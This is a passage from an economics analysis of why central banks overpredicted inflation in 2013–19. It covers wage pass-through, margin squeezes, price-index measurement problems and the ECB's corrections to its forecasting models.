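They then compared 255 industries from 2003 to 2016, using a regression of the form:

price growth = *β* × wage growth + *γ* × productivity growth + industry effect + quarter effect + residual

In services, a 10% rise in wages was associated with a price rise of about 1%. In manufacturing, the effect was close to zero. Part of this difference could reflect how much labour each industry uses. Multiplying wage growth by labour's share of sales adjusts for this, and a coefficient of 1 would then mean full pass-through. The estimated coefficient was about 0.2 for services and still not significant for manufacturing.

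These estimates may be too low, since some pay rises reflect better work and don't raise a firm's costs per unit. To isolate the pay rises that do raise unit costs, they used the rate at which workers move directly from one job to another. Firms that poach each other's staff bid up wages without making anyone more productive. This method gave roughly complete pass-through in services, though the estimate was imprecise. It gave no useful answer for manufacturing, because the whole sector is a single industry in the job data.

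In a longer series for manufacturing, which starts in 1993, pass-through adjusted for labour's share was 0.31 before 2003 and indistinguishable from zero afterwards.

Heise and colleagues explain the fall with a model in which firms watch their rivals' prices. When domestic wages rise, a domestic firm sets its price by this rule:

price change = *Γ*/(1 + *Γ*) × change in the industry's average price + 1/(1 + *Γ*) × labour share × wage change

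*Γ* (gamma) measures how readily a firm cuts its markup, the gap between its price and its cost, when it becomes expensive relative to its rivals. Firms with a larger market share have a higher *Γ*. Foreign firms don't face the wage rise, so they raise their prices only as far as the industry average moves. Suppose domestic wages rise by 10% and labour's share is 0.3, so full pass-through would raise prices by 3%:

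| Foreign firms' share of the industry | *Γ* | Price rise by domestic firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 3 | 1.9% |

More foreign competition lowers pass-through because more rivals keep their prices down. Market concentration, the share of sales held by the largest firms, also lowers it because large firms have larger markups to cut and more customers to lose. With no foreign rivals, *Γ* doesn't affect pass-through, since every firm faces the same wage rise.

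The industry data support both effects. In industries with no imports from China, a 10% wage rise went with a price rise of about 0.25%, and about half that where Chinese goods made up 10% of sales. In a separate estimate, the same wage rise went with a price rise of 1.4% in a perfectly competitive industry but only 0.4% where the four largest firms had half of the sales. Heise and colleagues can't tell which effect mattered more, because concentration rose most where imports did. Foreign competition may have driven weaker American firms out of business and left the larger ones with a bigger share of the market.

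The estimates also suggest that growing Chinese imports and industry concentration explain less than half of the fall in pass-through. The estimated effect of a 10% wage rise on prices fell from 0.47 points to zero. China's share of sales in the average manufacturing industry rose from about 1% in the early 1990s to about 10% in 2016, which would reduce the effect by about 0.12 points. The share of the four largest firms rose only from 33.2% in 1997 to 36.6% in 2012, which would reduce it by another 0.07. Adding the two contributions probably overstates their combined effect, since concentration and imports rose together.

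The disappearance of pass-through, whatever its cause, does not easily explain the missing inflation of 2013–19. It happened in the early 2000s, a decade earlier, so equations that economists estimated largely on later data should already have reflected it. The industry regressions also don't show how prices respond when wages rise everywhere at once, because the quarter effect removes wage growth that all industries share, just as it removed national changes when Hazell and colleagues compared American states. A manufacturer may absorb a pay rise that its competitors don't face but pass on one that they do.

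### Profit margins in the euro area

The euro area evidence fits the timing of the forecast errors better. Growth in wages and in unit labour costs, which are labour costs per unit of output, picked up strongly from mid-2017. According to Koester and colleagues, firms' profit margins were already lower than before the crisis, and they then shrank further. The margin here is the price of domestic output divided by unit labour costs, so roughly:

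growth in domestic prices = growth in unit labour costs + growth in the profit margin

If pay per worker rises by 2.5% and output per worker by 0.5%, unit labour costs rise by about 2%. If firms raise prices by only 1.5%, the margin shrinks by about 0.5%. Margins began to shrink just as wage equations became accurate again and price equations became inaccurate.

Firms may pass on less of a wage rise when demand didn't cause it. In the ECB's structural model, higher demand lets firms raise prices by more than their labour costs increase, so margins widen. If wages rise because workers gain bargaining power, firms pass on the cost only gradually and margins shrink. VAR studies of euro area data have found the same difference. On this view, weak demand held down both wages and prices in the early years, and supply shocks broke the link between them from about 2017.

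The ECB's decomposition of the forecast errors makes that story hard to accept. The markup shocks came mostly before the squeeze on margins, and demand was mostly stronger than expected, which should have strengthened pass-through. Supply shocks may have weakened pass-through in 2017–19, but the evidence doesn't show which shocks they were.

Low inflation may weaken the pass-through of labour costs to prices. Bobeica, Ciccarelli and Vansteenkiste found that, in the four largest euro area economies, labour costs affected prices less when inflation was low. In *Europe’s Wage-Price Puzzle*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Varghese (2019) reported that wage growth in Europe affected core inflation only two-thirds as much in the decade after the financial crisis as before it. He pointed to low inflation expectations, competition, and profits healthy enough to absorb higher pay.

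A one-third fall in the pass-through from wages to prices matters most when wage growth is rising. Suppose one extra point of wage growth used to add 0.6 points to inflation, which is a generous assumption, and now adds 0.4. If wage growth rises by one point, a forecaster using the old relationship will overpredict inflation by 0.2 points, a little under half of the worked model's error for 2017. If wage growth stays constant, the lower pass-through causes no further error.

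Market power is a more doubtful explanation. Kouvavas and co-authors estimate that the average markup of euro area firms rose by 28 percentage points between 1999 and 2018. Markups can rise while margins shrink because a markup compares the price with the cost of producing one more unit, whereas the margin compares it with average labour costs. Firms with high markups have more room to absorb higher costs, and their prices follow the business cycle less closely. But most of the rise in markups happened before the missing inflation or continued gradually during it, so equations estimated on data since 1999 would already reflect part of its effect.

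The margin squeeze needed to close the gap is modest at first. If smaller margins supplied the whole outside push in the worked model, they would have to shrink by about 0.45% in 2017 and 0.65% in 2018. A ratio of prices to unit labour costs of 1.40 would fall to about 1.385, which firms could easily bear. But they couldn't bear a squeeze indefinitely, so it can only delay the return of inflation for a few years.

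Shrinking margins also don't show why firms held their prices down. Margins shrink whenever prices rise more slowly than unit labour costs, whether because firms feared foreign competitors, expected low inflation or doubted that customers would pay more.

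## Checking the price index

Every explanation so far assumes that the published inflation figures are correct. If the index understated inflation, some of the missing inflation occurred but was not measured. In the worked model, the index would have had to understate 2017 inflation by 0.45 to 0.9 percentage points to explain the shortfall.

### How an index can mislead

A price index tracks the cost of the same purchases from month to month, which is harder for products that keep changing than for products like bread. Stock and Watson (2021), in *Slack and Cyclically Sensitive Inflation*, describe the main difficulties in the US PCE index. When a better product replaces an old one, statisticians have to decide how much of the price difference reflects quality. Suppose a $550 phone replaces a $500 one. If they value the improvement at $60, the index records a 2% price cut, but if they value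 it at $20, the index records a 6% rise. They sometimes estimate this value from the prices of individual features or from the extra cost of production, and in other cases make no adjustment.

New kinds of products, such as the first smartphones, have no earlier price to compare with. Some services have no market price, so statisticians have to estimate one. They estimate the price of a bank account, for example, from the interest that customers give up by keeping money in it. Stock and Watson judge that about 39% of US consumer spending goes to items with well-measured prices and 17% to items with serious measurement problems, including clothing and financial services.

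Even an accurate index can mislead a forecaster. Governments set some prices, and events in a single industry can move others. The index should include these prices, but forecasters can learn little from them about slack or expected inflation.

An index that is wrong by the same amount every year causes no forecast errors, because the equation's constant absorbs the mistake, just as it absorbs a steady drag from cheap imports. Suppose published inflation in the worked model is always 1 point higher than true inflation, and firms and workers respond to the true rate. If better methods then reduce the overstatement to 0.7 points, the next forecast will be 0.3 points too high. Later forecasts will be 0.15 points too high, because each includes half of the previous year's published inflation, which already reflects the new method. For the errors to grow from 0.25 points in 2016 to 0.65 in 2018,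 the overstatement would have to keep shrinking by larger amounts.

Most economists think consumer price indices overstate inflation. *Internet Rising, Prices Falling* (Goolsbee and Klenow, 2018) cites the Boskin Commission's estimate that new products alone made the US consumer price index overstate inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year. True inflation was therefore probably even lower than the published figures. Mismeasurement could have caused the forecast errors only if the overstatement shrank after 2012.

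### American phone plans in 2017

US core inflation rose in 2016 but then slipped back, and by autumn 2017 it was 1.3% over twelve months. Yellen partly blamed a fall in "quality-adjusted prices for wireless telephone services" in an October speech quoted by the blog Calculated Risk (2017). Phone companies often improve their plans without changing the fee. If a company offers twice as much data for the same money, the quality adjustment means statisticians can record a price cut even though customers' bills stay the same.

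A single price cut lowers the twelve-month inflation rate for a year. If phone plans make up 2% of the index and become 10% cheaper in March 2017, inflation is 0.2 percentage points lower through February 2018. The effect disappears in March 2018 because prices a year earlier already include the cut. Yellen therefore expected the weak monthly figures of early 2017 to hold down the annual rate until early 2018.

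She checked this explanation with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the items whose prices rose or fell the most. The trimmed mean slowed less than core inflation in 2017, as expected if a few unusual prices caused the slowdown. But Stock and Watson found that trimming also puts more weight on items such as housing, whose prices follow the business cycle. The trimmed mean may therefore have slowed less partly because the economy was strong.

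*What's Down with Inflation?* (Mahedy and Shapiro, 2017) also traces the 2017 dip mainly to mobile phone services. But core inflation had averaged only about 1.5% since the recession ended in 2009, and a price cut in 2017 can't explain the low inflation before it.

### American health care

To explain the longer shortfall, Mahedy and Shapiro divided core PCE inflation into two parts. They estimated a simple Phillips curve for each spending category using data from 1985 to 2007. They called a category procyclical if its inflation rose significantly when unemployment was low, and acyclical otherwise. Housing, restaurant meals and recreation were procyclical, while health care, financial services, clothing and transport were acyclical.

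They then compared each group's contribution to core inflation in 2017 with its average in 2002–07, the last long period of growth in which core inflation averaged 2%:

| Group | Share of the index | Change in contribution since 2002–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Procyclical categories | 42% | −0.05 points |
| Acyclical categories | 58% | −0.6 points |
| Health care alone (part of the acyclical group) | 20% | −0.3 points |

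Inflation in the procyclical categories had recovered as the Phillips curve implies. The shortfall was in the other categories, and half of it came from health care, where inflation fell from about 3.5% in the mid-2000s to an average of 1.1% in the five years to 2017.

Government policy was a major cause. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 and other laws slowed the growth of payments to doctors and hospitals under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The PCE index counts these payments as prices. Medicare's payments also influence what private insurers pay, so the slowdown spread to the rest of the health-care system.

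Unlike a constant bias, health care could help explain the overprediction, because its inflation rate fell after the recession and stayed low. In the worked model, a lasting drag of 0.3 points on inflation would make the next forecast 0.3 points too high and later ones 0.15 points too high. The later error is more than half the quarter-point average error in policymakers' core inflation projections for 2011–19.

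Mahedy and Shapiro go further and say that core inflation would have been above 2% for most of the period without the slowdown in health-care inflation. Their figures don't quite support this. Adding the 0.3-point drag from health care to average core inflation of 1.5% gives 1.8%. Calculating the drag from the full fall in health-care inflation raises it to about 0.5 points, which gives about 2.0%.

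The comparison with 2002–07 may also exaggerate how unusual the drag was. Acyclical inflation was low in the late 1990s and early 2000s too, and Yellen recalled that a shift to cheaper kinds of health insurance had held down inflation for several years in the 1990s. An equation estimated on data since 1990 already reflects some of those years.

Cheaper health care does not have to lower overall inflation permanently, because a central bank can let other prices rise faster. Yellen said that reaching 2% inflation might require looser monetary policy if such effects continued. In September 2017 she treated slow health-care inflation as a risk to her forecast, although it had already lasted for years.

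The explanation doesn't apply to the euro area. The HICP covers only the health-care costs that households pay themselves, so changes in what governments pay hospitals barely affect it.

### Which prices follow the business cycle

Stock and Watson studied whether poor measurement hides the link between inflation and the economy. They split the PCE index into 17 components and compared inflation in each with an index of economic activity from 1984 to early 2019. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always moved together, and 0 that they were unrelated. Six of the components show the range:

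| Component | Quality of measurement | Correlation with activity |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and hotels | Good | 0.67 |
| Housing, excluding energy | Good | 0.62 |
| Petrol and other energy goods | Good | −0.06 |
| Health care | Mixed | −0.04 |
| Clothing and footwear | Poor | −0.02 |
| Financial services and insurance | Poor | −0.12 |

Measurement is only part of the explanation. Petrol prices are easy to measure but depend on the world oil market, and health-care prices depend on government policy and negotiations with insurers. The prices that follow the cycle most closely are both well measured and set locally, so the data don't show how much each factor matters.

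Stock and Watson then built an index of cyclically sensitive inflation, choosing the weights that made it follow activity as closely as possible. Housing received half of the weight. The index's correlation with activity was 0.56 in 1984–99 and 0.66 from 2000 to early 2019, compared with 0.04 and 0.10 for core inflation. These correlations are high partly because they chose the weights using data from the same years. But the correlation was also 0.66 in 1961–83, which they had not used to choose the weights.

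This is good evidence that part of American inflation still responds to the economy, and that this response is hard to see in the core index. It does less to explain why inflation was below forecast, because a correlation, like the test by Hazell and colleagues, can't detect a steady shortfall.

### The 2015 kink in the euro area

The euro area data contain a clear distortion, but it makes inflation look higher. A change of method caused the 2015 kink in underlying inflation in the charts of Koester and colleagues. Eiglsperger (2019), in *A new method for the package holiday price index in Germany*, explains that German statisticians used to give winter and summer holidays different weights at different times of the year. From January 2019 they used fixed annual weights and estimated the prices of out-of-season trips, which gave the index higher peaks in summer and lower troughs in winter.

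The recalculated figures go back only to January 2015, so the inflation rates for 2015 compare prices under the new method with 2014 prices under the old one. Suppose the holiday index for July 2014 was 110 under the old method. In July 2015 it was 112 under the old method and 125 under the new one, and in July 2016 it was 127.5 under the new one. Holiday inflation is about 2% in both years when each comparison uses a single method, but the mixed comparison gives 13.6% for 2015. If holidays made up 2% of the whole index, the change of method would add more than 0.2 percentage points to headline inflation that July.

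Eurostat's *Improved calculation of HICP special aggregates and German package holidays methodological change* (2019) gives the actual revisions, in percentage points:

| Headline inflation | Monthly rates in 2015 | Monthly rates after 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.2 to +1.2 | −0.2 to +0.3 |
| Euro area | 0.0 to +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.1 |

The effect on underlying inflation is larger because holidays have a greater weight once energy and food are excluded. Energy and food make up about 29% of the HICP, so a 0.3-point revision to headline inflation becomes about 0.4 points for underlying inflation.

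An economist who compares old forecasts with the revised data will therefore underestimate how much those forecasts overpredicted inflation in 2015. Eiglsperger suggests using inflation rates from the old index up to December 2015 and from the new one afterwards. This removes the artificial rise and makes the run of low underlying inflation clearer.

Eurostat also keeps the figures as first published, which are closer to what forecasters were trying to predict. Their index levels have a break too, in January 2019, when the method changes, so an inflation rate calculated from them across that date will be wrong.

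The treatment of package holidays changed again in January 2025, this time in the Dutch index, and Statistics Netherlands replaced website prices for holiday centres with the prices customers paid (*Revision HICP 2025*, 2026).

### Digital goods

Computers, phones and phone services might explain some of the missing inflation, because their prices fall and their quality is hard to measure. Koester and colleagues calculate that such products lowered euro area headline inflation by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2018. The estimate is rough, because national statistical offices adjust for quality in different ways.

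The timing of this effect doesn't fit the overprediction of inflation in 2017–19. Prices of these products fell every year from 2000, so equations estimated on data since 1999 already include most of the effect. The effect then became somewhat smaller after about 2015. If it had shrunk from 0.15 to 0.10 percentage points, for example, forecasters would have underpredicted inflation by 0.05 points.

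### Online shopping

Online shopping could lower inflation by making it easier to compare prices. Yellen mentioned this as a more speculative reason why American firms might find it harder to raise prices. Online sales could also cause measurement problems if statisticians missed them.

Goolsbee and Klenow compared the CPI with sales records for more than two million products a month, which Adobe collected from online retailers between 2014 and 2017. For the same categories of goods, prices fell by 1.6% a year online and by 0.3% in the CPI.

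New products made the difference larger. About 44% of online sales outside clothing were of products that the same retailer had not sold the year before. Indices usually compare only products sold in both periods, so they miss the benefit of greater choice. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated that benefit with this formula:

overstatement of inflation = (growth in total spending − growth in spending on products sold in both years) ÷ (*σ* − 1)

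*σ* (sigma) measures how easily shoppers switch between products when prices change. If they switch easily, a new product is much like the old ones and adds little. The overstatement was 2.5 points a year with *σ* at 4 and 1.5 points with *σ* at 6. Both figures imply that total spending grew about 7.5 points faster than spending on existing products.

These numbers are large, but they mean that the CPI overstated inflation, and they apply to categories that make up only 19% of the index. If shoppers had bought everything in those categories online, the 1.3-point difference would have made the whole CPI overstate inflation by about 0.25 points. Online sales were only about 10% of American retail sales, so the actual overstatement was probably much smaller. Goolsbee and Klenow cite research by Alberto Cavallo suggesting that sales in shops resemble those online, in which case the new-product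 problem could affect far more of the index. That would make true inflation even lower and would not explain why the published rate was below forecast.

Competition from online retailers could lower the published rate as well, since shops may have to match their prices. ECB staff compared European countries with different levels of online shopping and found that this competition slightly lowered inflation in industrial goods from 2006 to 2018. These goods make up about a quarter of the HICP, so even an effect of 0.1 percentage points a year on their prices would lower headline inflation by less than 0.03 points.

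Online retail may also change how quickly prices respond to the economy. Koester and colleagues point out that sellers on Amazon can see their rivals' prices and change their own at little cost, which should make the Phillips curve steeper. But across euro area countries, they found that inflation responded less to unemployment where more people used the internet to look up goods. Neither a steeper nor a flatter curve can explain the low inflation of 2017–19.

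Faster repricing could have made some individual forecasts worse. Goolsbee and Klenow cite evidence that online prices follow exchange rates more closely than shop prices do. When the euro rose in 2017, goods prices may therefore have fallen sooner than forecasters expected. But that effect ends soon after the currency stops rising, and faster repricing would also have raised inflation faster than expected after the euro fell in 2014–15.

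Measurement problems and special price changes can therefore explain individual years and, in the United States, much of the drag from one large category. In the euro area, the estimated effects of digital goods and online shopping are too small or come at the wrong time to explain seven years of overprediction, and correcting the 2015 figures makes the overprediction slightly larger.

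## Correcting the model

By 2018, euro area inflation forecasters knew that the models had overpredicted underlying inflation for five years, but not which mix of causes was responsible. They could still correct a model by subtracting an amount from its forecasts or by changing the part that seemed most at fault. Both approaches work while inflation stays low, but they can cause large errors when it rises.

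### When to leave the model alone

Leaving the model unchanged makes sense when the errors have a known and temporary cause, such as the cut in American phone prices in 2017. It also makes sense when the errors came from the forecast's assumptions, which explain about half of the ECB's overprediction of inflation excluding energy. A forecaster who subtracted the whole 0.4 points from new forecasts would be assuming that oil prices would keep falling short of futures prices.

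The rest of the error is harder to dismiss, but few forecasts are available to judge it by. The standard test for bias sets a high bar, and the worked model's average error of −0.26, with a standard error of 0.14, doesn't clear it. But a forecaster can gain from correcting a bias without proving that it exists. Subtracting an estimate of the bias removes the bias and adds the mistake in the estimate, so it lowers the average squared error whenever:

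(true bias)² > (standard error of the estimate)²

If the true bias is close to −0.26, the left side is about 0.07 and the right side about 0.02, so the correction is worth making. The correction assumes that the bias will be the same next year, which is the main weakness of every such correction.

### Subtracting recent errors

The simplest correction is:

corrected forecast = model's forecast + average recent error

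The worked model forecasts 1.45% inflation for 2017, because the output gap is zero and inflation was 1.0% the year before. Subtracting 0.45 percentage points gives 1.0%, the actual rate. If the gap stays at zero and the forecaster subtracts 0.45 points every year, the forecast stays at 1.0%.

In a forecast for several years, the forecaster has to subtract the 0.45-point correction inside the equation each year. With a zero gap and no correction, the forecasts for three years are 1.45%, 1.68% and 1.79%. Subtracting 0.45 points from these figures gives 1.00%, 1.23% and 1.34%, so the forecast still rises. Subtracting it inside the equation keeps the forecast at 1.0%, because each year starts from the previous year's corrected figure. This has the same effect as lowering expected inflation from 1.9% to 1.0%, which is a stronger assumption than a routine adjustment seems to involve.

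The correction backfires if whatever was holding inflation down goes away. The table again takes a gap of zero and inflation of 1.0% the year before, but varies the outside push:

| Outside push | Actual inflation | Error of the uncorrected forecast (1.45%) | Error of the corrected forecast (1.00%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 1.00% | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| None | 1.45% | 0.00 | +0.45 |
| +0.45 | 1.90% | +0.45 | +0.90 |

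If the push reverses, for example because shortages replace cheap imports, the correction doubles the error and makes the central bank slower to raise interest rates just as inflation picks up.

If the push is equally likely to continue or disappear, subtracting half of it, about 0.23 points, minimizes the average squared error. The forecast is then wrong by about 0.23 points either way, and the average squared error is half what it would be with a full correction or none.

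Correcting for recent errors also removes too little when errors are growing. If the forecaster adds the average of the previous two years' errors, the worked model's forecast is 1.30% for both 2017 and 2018, which is still 0.30 points too high. In practice, the available errors are even older. When ECB staff forecast 2018 in March 2017, the last full year they could check was 2016.

### Letting the anchor move

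Instead of subtracting errors, a forecaster can let the rate to which inflation returns change over time. A simple rule is:

new anchor = (1 − *w*) × old anchor + *w* × last year's inflation

With *w* at 0.2, the worked model's anchor starts at 1.9% in 2013 and falls to 1.74% in 2014 and 1.30% by 2018. ECB staff put the trend in underlying inflation at the same level at the end of 2019. The lower anchor reduces the model's 2018 forecast from 1.65% to 1.35%.

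The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to decide each year whether the model is still wrong. But it treats every change in inflation alike, whatever the cause. If inflation jumped to 5% for a year because of an energy shortage, the anchor would rise from 1.30% to 2.04% and the next forecast would be 0.37 points higher, even if energy prices were about to fall. A smaller *w* would reduce this effect, but the anchor would have adjusted too slowly after 2013.

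Tying the anchor to long-run survey expectations makes it less sensitive to oil prices, but the surveys moved late. An anchor of 1.7%, about where the surveys stood in 2019, lowers the 2018 forecast only to 1.55%.

In January 2018, Hasenzagl, Pellegrino, Reichlin and Ricco published a forecast from a model whose trend follows long-run expectations. According to their later VoxEU article, they predicted headline inflation of 1.1% for 2019 and close to 1% for the next five years. The ECB was then projecting 1.5% for 2019, and by September 2019 it had cut that to 1.2%. The five-year forecast was too low, because inflation rose far above 1% in 2021 and 2022.

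Re-estimating the whole equation on recent data is risky when those data come mostly from the puzzle years. In the worked model's five years, inflation stayed at 1.0% while the output gap rose from −3 to +1. Regressing inflation on the gap for those years gives a slope of zero and a constant of 1.0. The resulting equation fits perfectly but would forecast 1.0% inflation in any boom or slump.

### Changing slack, foreign variables or assumptions

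Assuming more slack or lower expected inflation can correct the worked model's 2017 forecast equally well, but the two corrections have different policy implications. If there is hidden slack, extra stimulus can bring inflation back to 1.9% by closing the gap. If expectations have fallen to 1.0%, closing the gap is not enough, and the central bank has to raise expectations or keep output above potential. A forecaster who assumes more slack only because it fits the data may therefore give policymakers the wrong advice even when the forecast is right.

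A more ambitious change lets a slump affect productivity. In a recession firms invest less in new technology, so productivity grows more slowly and costs per unit of output fall less than usual. In the recovery, investment picks up and better technology holds costs down. Darracq Paries, Notarpietro and colleagues (2021), in *Review of macroeconomic modelling in the Eurosystem*, cite research by Schmöller and Spitzer in which this mechanism helps explain both the missing disinflation and the missing inflation. But in 2017–19 euro area productivity grew less than ECB staff had forecast, which should have made inflation higher than expected.

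The evidence for adding foreign variables is weak, and forecasters would also have to predict those variables. Staff overpredicted world trade from 2012 to 2016. If the worked model had a term equal to 0.1 times the foreign output gap, overpredicting that gap by two points would add 0.2 points to the forecast error.

Replacing the oil price assumption is unlikely to help, since Eurosystem staff found no method that consistently beat futures prices. Staff can at least show how uncertain the assumption is. Darracq Paries and colleagues report simulations with one of the ECB's models in which oil prices 50% above or below the December 2020 assumption were quite plausible. Reporting such a range doesn't correct a biased forecast, however.

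### Averaging many models

Averaging the forecasts of many models reduces errors that differ from one model to the next. If *N* models have equally large errors and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ* (rho), then:

variance of the average's error = variance of one model's error × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

Averaging 550 models would remove almost all of the error if the models' errors were uncorrelated, but it reduces the typical error by only about 11% if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. After mid-2017, nearly all of Bobeica and Sokol's equations left the same shortfall in inflation unexplained, so averaging them could not remove it.

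Averaging works better when the models disagree about the cause. The table shows the worked model's 2018 forecast with the main corrections applied, alongside two possible outcomes. Either inflation stays at 1.0%, as it did, or the unexplained shortfall disappears and inflation rises to 1.65%.

| Choice | 2018 forecast | Error if inflation is 1.0% | Error if inflation is 1.65% |
|---|---|---|---|
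| Leave the model alone | 1.65% | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Add the average of the last two errors | 1.30% | −0.30 | +0.35 |
| Let the anchor follow past inflation, with *w* at 0.2 | 1.35% | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Tie the anchor to surveys, at 1.7% | 1.55% | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Lower the output gap from +1 to −1 | 1.25% | −0.25 | +0.40 |
| Average of the five | 1.42% | −0.42 | +0.23 |

A correction loses as much in one case as it gains in the other. The average is never the best choice, but it is reasonable for a forecaster who doesn't know the cause because it is never the worst.

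### What the ECB changed in its models

The ECB re-estimated its structural model, the New Area-Wide Model, three times between 2013 and 2019. Staff kept overpredicting underlying inflation, although their projections don't come from that model alone. Coenen, Karadi and colleagues (2018) extended the model in *The New Area-Wide Model II* and updated its data to the end of 2014. They mainly wanted to add banks and bond purchases, so that staff could estimate the effects of the ECB's crisis measures.

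One of the smaller extensions deals directly with low inflation. It is a version of the moving anchor, in which households and firms gradually revise their view of what the ECB is aiming for:

perceived objective = (1 − *w*) × last quarter's perceived objective + *w* × inflation over the past year + shock

The ECB's actual inflation objective stays fixed. When the perceived objective falls below it, firms and workers agree to smaller price and wage increases. They also spend less, because they think the ECB is satisfied with lower inflation and so expect higher interest rates than it will actually set. The formula uses inflation across all consumer spending, including energy, so a long period of cheap oil also lowers the perceived objective.

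Two other extensions bear on the puzzle. The first version of the model assumed a fixed equilibrium real interest rate, so after a lasting slowdown in productivity growth, the interest rates it implied were too high. The new version lets the central bank lower its estimate of the equilibrium rate. Coenen and colleagues also changed how firms set prices, so that a firm loses customers quickly if it charges more than its competitors. Prices then respond little to the business cycle, so the model can fit the flat euro area Phillips curve without assuming that firms hardly ever change their prices.

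In January 2022, *Update and Re-estimation of NAWM II* (Coenen, Gumiel and colleagues, 2022) updated the model again, adding data up to the end of 2019 to cover the rest of the low-inflation years. The estimated slope of the Phillips curve was virtually unchanged, which is further evidence against a flattening of the curve in those years.

After seven years of overprediction, they also raised the model's fixed inflation objective from 1.9% to 2% to match the target that the ECB adopted in July 2021. In the worked model, the same change would raise a one-year forecast by 0.05 points and the long-run forecast by 0.1. The change is defensible because the fixed objective represents the ECB's aim, while the perceived objective is free to drift. But the model can forecast low inflation correctly only if the perceived objective falls far enough.

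The same update cut the model's long-run real interest rate from 2% to 1.25%. This change and the new objective together lower the normal level of the ECB's interest rate from 3.9% to 3.25%. The ECB therefore has about two-thirds of a percentage point less room to cut before it reaches the effective lower bound.

*Introducing ECB-BASE* (Angelini, Bokan and colleagues, 2019) presented the ECB's other new model, the forerunner of a set of country models meant to replace an older multi-country model in the projections. ECB-BASE is semi-structural, meaning its equations follow economic theory more loosely than a structural model's in order to fit the data better. Its main inspiration was the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model. The estimates use data from 1995 to 2016, which include the first four years of low inflation.

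In most of ECB-BASE, households and firms form expectations from a small VAR of interest rates, prices and the output gap. The part that determines wages and domestic prices instead assumes that they understand how the economy works, so forecasters using the model could still expect inflation to return to target too readily. However, the model makes forecasts easier to correct. Staff can insert add-factors, which are adjustments to individual equations, and Angelini and colleagues propose using patterns in past residuals to improve new forecasts, a systematic version of subtracting recent errors.

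Large sets of Phillips curves also became a regular check on the projections. Each national central bank forecasts its own country and the ECB combines the results, so a mistake about the euro area as a whole can go unnoticed. The Banco de España averages nine Phillips curves for the whole area, with different measures of slack and expectations. According to Darracq Paries and colleagues, this average suggested that inflation could be slightly lower than staff projected in December 2020. The best measure of expectations was a European Commission survey that asks consumers about prices over the next twelve months. This supports the argument that forecasters had relied too much on professionals' expectations.

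### The 2021 reviews

For its strategy review, the ECB asked staff from across the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, to assess their models and their use of inflation expectations. The assessment of the models by Darracq Paries and colleagues was favourable overall. They thought that the range of models was adequate and that the projection models had been fairly resilient during the crises. But they found several weaknesses that bear on the missing inflation:

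- Many national central banks admitted that their treatment of expectations, often purely backward-looking, was "not fully satisfactory".
- Most models ignored long-run trends or took them as given from outside.
- Staff did not systematically allow for the effective lower bound when they used the models to compare policies.
- Few models allowed for a Phillips curve that bends, mainly because such models are hard to solve and estimate.

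They recommended that projection models include trends in growth, the natural rate of interest and the central bank's inflation target, at least as outside inputs. The Banque de France had already built a new model similar to FRB/US, and the Bundesbank was exploring the use of expectations generated by a VAR.

The review also found that inflation in the national models generally returns to each country's own long-run average. Since the financial crisis, that average had fallen in some countries without rising to compensate in others, such as Germany. In a currency union of two equally large countries whose inflation averages 1.2% and 1.8%, the combined forecast would settle at 1.5% even if both output gaps were zero. Darracq Paries and colleagues consider this a problem because policymakers could mistake the shortfall from target for a sign that a balanced economy needs more stimulus. In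 2017, however, having forecasts return to a rate below target would have made them more accurate.

If the national models already had lower anchors during the low-inflation years, something else must have pushed the published forecasts up towards 1.8%. Staff judgement is the obvious candidate, and Koester and colleagues name it as a source of overprediction in the longer forecasts. But the evidence is indirect, because the review describes practice around 2020, not in each earlier year.

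The other 2021 review, *Inflation expectations and their role in Eurosystem forecasting* by Baumann, Darracq Paries and colleagues, found that forecasting models do better when they include measures of inflation expectations. Survey and market measures both beat simple statistical forecasts, but neither was consistently better than the other. The review doesn't recommend a single replacement for the old anchor, with good reason, since the measures give different dates for when expectations slipped.

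### Separating models from judgement

A lower forecast doesn't mean that anyone has corrected the model. Staff may simply have adjusted the result by hand, and someone who later checks the forecasts needs to know which happened. Darracq Paries and colleagues describe how ECB staff use ECB-BASE to separate the two. Starting from the previous quarter's forecast, they run the model three times:

1. They change only the assumptions, such as oil prices and interest rates. The difference from the previous forecast is the effect of the new assumptions.
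2. They also add the latest economic data but keep the previous judgement, which the model stores as residuals for future quarters. The further change is the effect of the new data.
3. They replace that judgement with residuals that follow their own past pattern. The result is a forecast from the model alone, and the gap between it and the published forecast measures staff judgement.

In December 2020, for example, the second run matched the published inflation forecast but not the growth forecast. Staff had adjusted the growth forecast by hand for new lockdowns, which the model could not predict.

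The measured judgement depends on how the third run treats past errors. In the worked model, the plain equation forecasts 1.65% for 2018. If the model assumes that the 2017 error of −0.45 points will continue, it forecasts 1.20%. Staff who published 1.50% would appear to have lowered the forecast by 0.15 points in the first case and raised it by 0.30 points in the second. They might believe they had corrected for the overprediction, although they had undone two-thirds of the 0.45-point correction.

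Judgement can correct a forecast faster than a model update can. Staff can apply it within a forecasting round, whereas the New Area-Wide Model's data stopped in 2014 until the update of January 2022. But judgement is harder to test, since it may change with every forecast and may not be written down as an equation. Central banks still measure it imperfectly. The Central Bank of Malta lists better measurement of judgement among the "quick wins" proposed in a December 2025 ECB report on the projection models used across the European Union's central banks. Slides from the ECB (2025) show New Area-Wide Model II and ECB-BASE as current models, so the main tools built around the end of the low-inflation period are still in use.

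### Other central banks

The Federal Reserve's clearest correction was to its estimate of slack. Between 2012 and 2019, policymakers repeatedly cut their estimate of the longer-run unemployment rate. These were judgements by individual officials and did not require any change to the staff's model. The cuts lowered the inflation forecast from Yellen's equation, but not below 2%, the rate used in the equation for expected inflation.

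The Fed's FRB/US model, in use since 1996, treats long-run expected inflation as a separate variable, which staff measure mainly from surveys of professional forecasters. Users can assume that people forecast with a small VAR or that they know the whole model, but neither assumption corrects the forecast if the long-run figure is too high. The surveys stayed at about 2% during the low-inflation years, so updating the model with new survey data did little to remove the overprediction.

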